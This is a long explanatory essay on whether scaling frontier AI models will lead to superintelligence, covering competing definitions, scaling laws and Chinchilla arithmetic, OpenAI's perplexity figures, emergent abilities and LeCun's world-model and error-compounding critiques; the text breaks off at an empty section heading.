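# Whether scaling frontier AI will produce superintelligence, and how AI labs plan for it

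## What superintelligence and scaling mean

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. For decades, it was mainly philosophers who discussed the idea, but AI companies now plan for it. OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence in its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*.

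Frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, owe much of their ability to scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models while keeping the methods broadly the same. People disagree about whether further scaling will produce superintelligence, and they use both terms in several senses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds that loose definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

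### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. The report equates this with the "competent" grade on an earlier scale of AI ability. According to *What is AI superintelligence?*, an explainer from the Australian research centre ADM+S, a competent system is as good as half of *skilled* adults, which is a higher standard for tasks that require training.

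Other definitions are economic. Sarma and colleagues count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they note that OpenAI's founding charter has a similar framing. According to Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 4*, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in revenue. The same chapter argues that every version has a problem, because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level to match.

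Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This rules out systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. As a benchmark, they use tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group and would need perhaps a tenth of the time, or about one year.

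Limiting the human group to the tools of 2010 keeps the bar fixed. Otherwise it would keep moving as better tools made people more capable. At the extreme, the group could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no machine would ever qualify.

Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which two of the report's co-authors devised in 2007. For an agent π it is

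Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore weigh more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the score for a real system. Its use here is to treat intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are two regions a long way apart, so that neither needs a sharp edge.

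The older definition of superintelligence compares the machine with individual minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The reference publisher EBSCO similarly defines it as a general intelligence vastly beyond the smartest human mind. OpenAI has used the term more loosely. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

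These definitions would classify the same system differently. Imagine one that beats the best living specialists at several dozen important kinds of work, including programming, mathematics and drug design, and performs like an ordinary professional at everything else. It would be a superintelligence by Pachocki's wording but not by Bostrom's, which requires it to excel in virtually all domains. By DeepMind's definition, it would be past AGI but well short of superintelligence. If its makers improved it until it far exceeded the best individual at everything, it would meet Bostrom's definition. It would meet DeepMind's only if it could also outdo the twenty thousand experts, perhaps by running as many copies at once.

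The unevenness in this example is realistic. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* claimed that AI systems could already outperform the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions, but conceded that they were "spikey" and had serious weaknesses.

OpenAI has also used the term in more than one sense. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026), a brief news summary, says the company's April 2026 policy report described systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. That standard shifts as AI improves, which DeepMind deliberately avoided in its own definition. OpenAI's November statement sets no fixed threshold and treats superintelligence as a matter of degree.

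In the United States, "super intelligence" is also an official term for AI in general, so a federal agency that uses it may be referring to a chatbot. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the order binds only the executive branch and does not change the statutory definition of AI.

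### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are adjustable numbers called weights. The model acquires its abilities through training instead of having them programmed by hand. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, over many such corrections, the network forms internal representations of patterns in its data.

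The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each successive token, a word or part of one, in an enormous body of text. Developers track progress by the loss on text held out of training. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

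In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki gives log-perplexities (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to below about 2.2. These drops look small compared with the difference in what the models can do. Pachocki concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

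In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The reward can come from human judgements or, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Pachocki said in a 2025 interview that human feedback can handle messier problems but does not scale as well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*.

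After training, a model's weights normally stay frozen, and the remaining computation is test-time compute, which the model spends on a question while someone is using it. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, produce several attempts and select among them, or use outside tools such as a program that runs code. None of this changes the weights, so a useful method that the model works out for one user is not available to the next unless the developer stores the result or trains on it. This is why continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting skills after training, is so often described as a missing capability.

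People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Pachocki says that pretraining creates the intelligence and the later techniques draw out what is already latent in it. If he is right, pretraining is the stage to watch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. The history of the last few years gives his objection some support.

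### Three things that scaling can mean

Until about 2023, scaling mostly meant more pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Much of the progress between those models came from doing more or less the same thing at larger sizes. OpenAI increased pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

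Developers turned to scaling reinforcement learning instead. Genewein and colleagues write that, over roughly the past year, the later training stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use. Microsoft AI (2026), introducing its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, reports a procedure built for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. In a log-linear climb, performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of training, so it keeps improving, but each equal gain multiplies the total training required by the same factor. If a model gains ten points as training goes from one thousand steps to two thousand, it needs a total of four thousand steps to gain another ten.

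Scaling can also mean using more computation when a model runs. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, whereas longer reasoning costs money each time. Perplexity, the usual measure of pretraining, does not capture the benefit, because chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity. Pachocki lists this limitation of the measure in the passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. The two newer kinds of scaling also strengthen each other, because reinforcement learning trains models to use long reasoning well.

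Someone who says scaling has stalled, or that it is working, may therefore be right about one kind of scaling and wrong about another. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. The models got much better over that time, and Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

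OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster, after a break in February 2026. The data cover 13 models and a single test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact but allows that it could be, and he mentions a worry that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make the decline before 2026 look slower than it was.

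Even if we take a steeper fall in loss at face value, we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from size, because better algorithms and better data also lower the loss. Forecasters often account for algorithms by using effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from more efficient methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, because computation per dollar improves by about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows by about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. On those numbers, algorithmic progress is the largest single factor, though it comes mostly from small ideas that accumulate.

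### Four separate claims

Discussions of scaling to superintelligence tend to treat four claims as one: that capability keeps rising with scale, that scale alone will produce AGI, that AGI will lead to superintelligence, and that this will happen soon. Each requires different evidence, and a person can accept some without the others.

The claim that capability keeps rising has the most data behind it. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular curves that relate computation, data and model size to loss, a measure of prediction error. But the relationship between loss and particular abilities is much less regular. Progress could also be disappointing in practice even if capability keeps rising, if every further gain costs several times as much as the last.

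The claim that scale alone will produce AGI is stronger. A model might keep improving at everything its training rewards and still be unable, for instance, to learn a job over months. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that current methods are insufficient for AGI, and they list continual learning, better memory and robust decision-making among the gaps. Yet they class work on these gaps as an evolution of current methods, and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for changes such as wholly new architectures. Two researchers could therefore expect the same systems to be built in the same way and still disagree about whether scaling alone had produced them.

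The step from AGI to superintelligence does not depend on how AGI was reached. The simplest argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence is that software can be copied. With enough computers, a developer with one human-level system could run millions of copies, each faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a population would fall short of superintelligence, even if no copy were smarter than a human. The argument depends on their definition of superintelligence, which compares the AI system with groups of people. It also assumes that the copies would work well together, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether near-identical models gain from collaboration as a varied group of people does. They also describe a new paradigm and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as other routes to superintelligence.

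The claim that superintelligence will arrive soon is the one that depends most on definitions. Pachocki said in 2025 that superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away, by his loose definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Framing a question differently, without changing the definition, moved answers by ten to fifteen years. Part of the gap between the two dates reflects the difference between machines being able to do a job and actually being used to do it. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate disputes about capability from disputes about how fast AI spreads and how abruptly it improves.

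Some researchers and company leaders think scaling current methods, with incremental improvements, will be enough to produce superintelligence, while others think new ideas are needed first. A third group expects AI to advance and spread gradually, with people and institutions adapting as it does.

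## The view that scaling current methods is enough

People who think current methods will suffice generally argue that as a developer adds computation and data, a neural network gets better at prediction by an amount researchers can forecast. Better prediction, in their view, brings new abilities, including many that nobody set out to build. They also argue that the supply of computation and data is growing quickly and that nothing in the method limits AI to human-level ability. They conclude that a developer who keeps scaling should reach AGI and then surpass it, with steady engineering improvements but no fundamentally new idea.

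Few people think that scaling current methods is enough by itself. In a post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki argues in detail for a link between prediction and ability, but he expects research advances to matter as well as bigger computers. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide much of the argument that AI could go beyond AGI, but they treat scaling as one of four routes to superintelligence, which could all proceed at once.

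### Scaling laws

The quantitative part of the case goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained language models of many sizes and found that loss followed a power law as they increased the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), the amount of text or the computation. In a power law, every tenfold increase in an input lowers the loss by the same percentage. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could therefore train small models and extend the curve to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

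Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on held-out text, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because several different words could reasonably come next in most sentences. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

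Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale the size penalty is about 0.083 and the data penalty about 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger would take about 100 times as much computation, because training computation is roughly proportional to N times D. The penalties would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. The part of the loss that training can reduce would halve, from 0.247 to 0.124.

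If the developer had enlarged only the model, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.163 and the loss would have stopped at about 1.89. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate, and that the large models of the time were trained on too little data for their size. With the same amount of training computation, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times as large.

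*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the published coefficients did not fit it well and that their stated precision was implausible for the number of models. The paper's own values were roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89 and removes 56% of the reducible part instead of half. The general pattern still holds. But the estimate of E moved by 0.13, slightly more than the entire reduction in loss from the hundredfold increase in the original example, so researchers knew much less about how far the loss could eventually fall than about the pattern of its decline.

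Optimists can cite this formula because it contains no point before the floor at which progress stops, and sceptics can cite it because each further halving requires about another factor of 100. The formula covers only loss. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, and they cite cases where the simple versions break down.

### Why better prediction might bring intelligence

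It isn't obvious that training a model to predict the next token should make it intelligent. Pachocki's explanation starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression, so he calls a pretrained model a "compressor".

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains how predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, someone with the same model can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Arithmetic coding can store a long text to within a couple of bits of the sum of these values. Pretraining minimises their average, so training a model to predict a text also trains it to fit that text into the smallest possible file.

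To compress varied data well, a model has to use the regularities that produced the data. For example, a file of computer code might define a function and then list the result it should return for a certain input. A model can predict most of the file from grammar and common phrases, but to give the correct result a high probability, it needs to do something close to running the function. Once the model has learned the easy regularities, further improvements have to come from harder ones like this.

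There is some evidence that what models learn this way is general. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, compressed images and recorded speech more than the standard formats PNG and FLAC did. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These percentages leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is far larger than the files it compressed, so it is impractical for storage. The result is still hard to explain if the model had learned only facts about language.

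DeepMind's more theoretical argument takes this idea to its limit. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data so far. Each explanation starts with a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, and the predictor then shifts weight towards the explanations that predict well. If a program of K bits describes the true source of the data, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most about K bits more than that of a forecaster who already knows the source, however long the data continues. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the extra loss over a million tokens averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per token.

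Marcus Hutter, a co-author on the DeepMind report, later added a planner that uses such a predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The resulting agent would do best on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues call this agent Universal AI and treat it as the endpoint of the continuum on which AGI and superintelligence lie. If it is the right endpoint, prediction and planning are enough for general intelligence in principle, and human ability is only one point on the continuum.

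This holds only in principle, because no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. His theorem does not establish how much computation a neural network would need to get close to it, or whether the text and other data available to developers contain enough information. The theory therefore makes it implausible that the *objective* of pretraining imposes a limit at human level, but leaves open whether pretraining as companies practise it will reach that level.

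Supporters also cite the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that during seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Chess programs that relied on enormous searches beat those that encoded human strategy, and Go, speech recognition and computer vision later followed a similar pattern. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling price of computation and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

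Sutton's essay is a good reason to distrust hand-built substitutes for learning. It is a weaker reason to expect superintelligence from today's models, because several general methods could fit its argument. Sutton now criticizes large language models, arguing that they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience.

### What OpenAI's figures add

Pachocki cites OpenAI's own record to support his claim that later training draws out abilities already latent in the pretrained model. He says that GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing after pretraining, and that OpenAI noticed this ability and developed it into the first reasoning models.

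Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the log-perplexities on OpenAI's chart use natural logarithms. The average probability of the correct token is therefore e^(−loss), which is about e^(−0.99) = 0.37 for GPT-3.5 and e^(−0.91) = 0.40 for GPT-4. If the scores were in bits, as in Greene's formula, the probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.53.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
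|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

These are geometric averages, so confident mistakes lower them more than they would lower ordinary averages. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.1 has a geometric average of 0.3 and an ordinary average of 0.5.

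The difference of three percentage points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compounds over a long text. For 100 tokens of typical code from OpenAI's test set, GPT-4 gives the exact sequence about e^8, or 3,000, times as much probability as GPT-3.5 does. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about e^15, or 3 million, times as much as GPT-4. Since long tasks require many consecutive steps to go right, this makes it easier to see how a slight fall in average loss could accompany a large change in what a model can do.

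Mathematics is Pachocki's main example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, according to The Free Press Journal. After the company upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. He expects more surprises as models reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he admits that OpenAI does not know what those surprises will be and may not be testing for them.

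This evidence is suggestive, and it comes from the company that knows these models best. But Pachocki matched abilities to scores after seeing both, and an upgraded model may differ from its predecessor in more than its pretraining. His chart also plots loss against dates rather than training computation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Raschka reads the chart as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would still like to see the same points plotted against computation. The company attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, which combines new ideas with larger inputs, and only partly to the automation of its research.

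### From more computation to superintelligence

Estimates of how fast scale might increase usually start from Genewein and colleagues' figure of roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. They multiply yearly growth in computation per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down. Computation per dollar has improved at its present rate for six decades, while the other two trends go back about one decade, and the estimate leaves open whether each can continue. Algorithmic efficiency is measured by how much computation developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, such as that of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 6 times a year, which would raise the product to 22.5. Errors in the three factors also multiply,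 so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

At tenfold growth a year, the hundredfold increase in the Chinchilla example takes two years. If the trend lasted a decade and better algorithms counted fully as extra computation, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. If Hoffmann's original formula also held far beyond the range of his experiments, the loss would fall to within about 0.01 of its floor, leaving almost no room for better prediction.

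Nobody has established how abilities grow with effective compute. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces steady progress and no explosion. If abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues say a definitive answer is impossible and allow for anything in between.

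Their argument about running many copies avoids the problem because it does not require the individual system to become smarter. After the decade of growth described above, a developer could run more copies than there are people in the world for every copy it can run today.

Far fewer copies would reach DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. A group of 20,000 experts does 200,000 years of work in ten years. A developer could match this in one year with 200,000 expert-level copies at human speed, or with 20,000 that worked ten times as fast. If it could afford only 20 copies at human speed at first, tenfold yearly growth would bring it to 200,000 in four years. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that minimum rate, the same expansion would take a little under seven years without any growth in spending.

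The arithmetic assumes that the work divides neatly. If a tenth of the experts' ten-year project consists of steps that no one can split up or speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow, that tenth alone takes the entire year. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so they may all miss the same mistake. And DeepMind's definition of AGI requires only the ability of the median person, not that of an expert, and a hundred thousand people of average ability would not necessarily find a proof that one good mathematician could.

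These objections are about degree, and a developer could weaken each of them by training copies to specialise or by improving the underlying model. The more basic limitation is that the argument assumes a human-level system already exists. Although it makes the step from AGI to superintelligence look short, it doesn't help show that scaling current methods produces AGI.

### Whether anyone can predict the abilities

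That claim rests on the link between loss and ability, which Pachocki concedes is hard to use for forecasting. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would be catastrophic, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where. A forecaster who can predict next year's loss to two decimal places may still not know whether the model will be able to run a business.

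*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, collected tasks that small models could not do and larger ones could. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this improvement. Since the paper appeared, researchers have argued about whether larger models' abilities can be predicted from smaller ones.

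Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time answers about 3% of the questions correctly. At 80% it answers 11% correctly, at 90% it answers 35%, and at 95% it answers 60%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, the curves became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods.

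In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same data, with text split into tokens the same way. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. This supports Pachocki's choice to track loss, at least among models trained in similar ways.

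The two findings are compatible, because some jumps can come from scoring and others from the model. In practice, all-or-nothing scores often matter more, because an ability can improve smoothly and still become useful quite suddenly. For example, a proof with one false step is invalid, and an attack on a computer network that fails at the last stage gets the attacker nothing.

This unpredictability only partly supports the view that scaling is enough. Past models acquired abilities that many people did not expect, so future models may acquire abilities that today's models lack. But that record does not show that a particular missing ability, such as learning a job over several months, will appear at 0.70 or any other score.

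### The years when loss hardly moved

OpenAI's chart is flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when progress came from reasoning training, and this is harder to reconcile with Pachocki's view. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 have similar scores. If perplexity were a complete measure of intelligence, the two models would be about equally intelligent.

One reply is that OpenAI had not tried very hard to lower the loss in those years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT releases had each been about 100 times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that it used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025. A run of that size would probably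 have used about half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Meanwhile, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. On this account, OpenAI paused scaling up pretraining because it had better uses for its chips.

Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the earlier trend. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. This is consistent with the researchers' expectation, though the chart does not show how much computation went into those models.

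Another reply is that reasoning training is scaling too. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software (the "harness", which gives the model tools and manages its work) lets it apply the knowledge. A company can put more computation into any of these. The flat years are therefore evidence against perplexity as a sufficient measure of progress, and against the idea that pretraining alone drives progress. They are much weaker evidence against the broader claim that progress comes from putting more computation into existing methods.

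But in 2022 "current methods" meant pretraining with some adjustment afterwards, and using reinforcement learning to train long reasoning was a new idea, or at least a new use of an old one. If supporters count every addition as part of the current method once it works, no evidence could show that scaling was insufficient. Pachocki's version is easier to test, because he holds that later training draws out what pretraining has already made possible. If so, the gains from reasoning training should run out on a fixed pretrained model and resume on a better one. The sudden success with open mathematical problems at 0.76 fits that prediction, but it is a single case.

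### How far to trust the measurements

The flat stretch may be misleading. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern about a measurement artefact, and Mowshowitz, despite his doubts, notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

Any distortion from longer tokens would date from GPT-4o, when OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token, and will look worse than GPT-4. This could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it couldn't easily explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

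Testing on code raises a different problem. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI keeps its snapshot of company code fixed, which makes its models comparable over time. But Raschka lists the proportion of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that can still improve pretraining. A developer who raises that proportion should expect a lower loss on code, whether or not the model gets better at medicine or law. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the general ability of old models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most.

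His post, which Mint reproduces, lists further weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. Companies use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief has made the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Chinchilla loss of 1.94 and GPT-4's 0.91, for instance, come from different kinds of text, so the gap between them does not measure progress. Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. PYMNTS also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

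The last item on Pachocki's list is that nobody knows the floor, the equivalent of E in Hoffmann's formula, which affects how we read every number on the chart. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the loss that models could ever eliminate if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to appear to slow as models approach the floor, the lowest perplexity they can reach, while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, since the patterns left to learn at that stage should be the hardest to find. But if a rapid fall in loss is evidence of growing intelligence, and a slow fall near an unknown floor is compatible with even faster growth, then loss alone can never be evidence against his view.

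## The view that new ideas are needed first

Most people who hold this view accept that scaling still works. Most leading AI researchers agree that more data and computation will keep making frontier models more powerful in the immediate future, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The doubters think these models will still lack something general intelligence needs, though they disagree about what. If any of them is right, a company could bring its pretraining loss close to the minimum and still not have AGI.

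### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, he holds that systems that generate text one token at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. A world model is an internal representation of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. For example, someone carrying a full cup of coffee through a crowded room can imagine two routes and reject the one that ends in a collision, whereas LeCun thinks a text predictor has mostly learned how people write about spilled coffee.

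He also thinks that text leaves out most of what people learn from. In talks he has estimated that a large language model trains on about 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about as much data. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn from it.

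LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network turns each part of a video into a list of numbers that captures the gist without the detail. Another network then predicts the list for one part from the list for another. The system can learn that a tree trunk will stay still without having to predict how every leaf will move. Its designers have to prevent a trivial solution in which the first network produces the same list for everything, making every prediction correct. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, learned to move specific objects on command, though it had not seen them before.

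But a text predictor might develop a world model without anyone designing one, because knowing how the world works helps with prediction. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Transformer reports that the model's internal activity came to represent the board and that the model used that representation to play. However, when researchers later trained models to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, the map implied by the models' routes contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

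The two experiments suggest that next-token training can produce a world model, and that good predictions don't guarantee a sound one. Both used small, single-purpose models, so neither measures what is inside a frontier model in 2026.

### Errors over long outputs

LeCun's other well-known argument is that models become less likely to complete a task correctly as the number of steps grows. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% only postpones the problem, because the model still fails more than 99% of the time at 5,000 steps.

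The argument's weak point is its assumption that every error is fatal. People also make mistakes at every stage of a long project, and they finish because they notice most of them. If a model with a 1% error rate per step catches and repairs 95% of its errors, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.05%. It then completes 100 steps 95% of the time and 500 steps 78% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, to about 8% at 5,000, so a very long task needs better checking or more of it.

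Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a more general version of LeCun's result. His proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption fits a model whose every word counts towards the final answer, but fits poorly for one that can write a draft, find a mistake and start again. Majumdar also shows that an outside checker that repairs the text slows the decline. He expects this to work well for code, where a program can check syntax and types as the model writes, and badly for poetry, where the quality of a line depends on lines not yet written.

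Recent work with code supports the reply to LeCun. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven translation of Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A model that never corrected itself could get only about one line in 720,000 wrong if it were to have an even chance of writing that many lines without an error. The system much more likely made many mistakes and fixed them when the code failed to run. LeCun's arithmetic remains a serious problem for work such as business strategy, where an early mistake goes unnoticed for months.

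### Learning from experience

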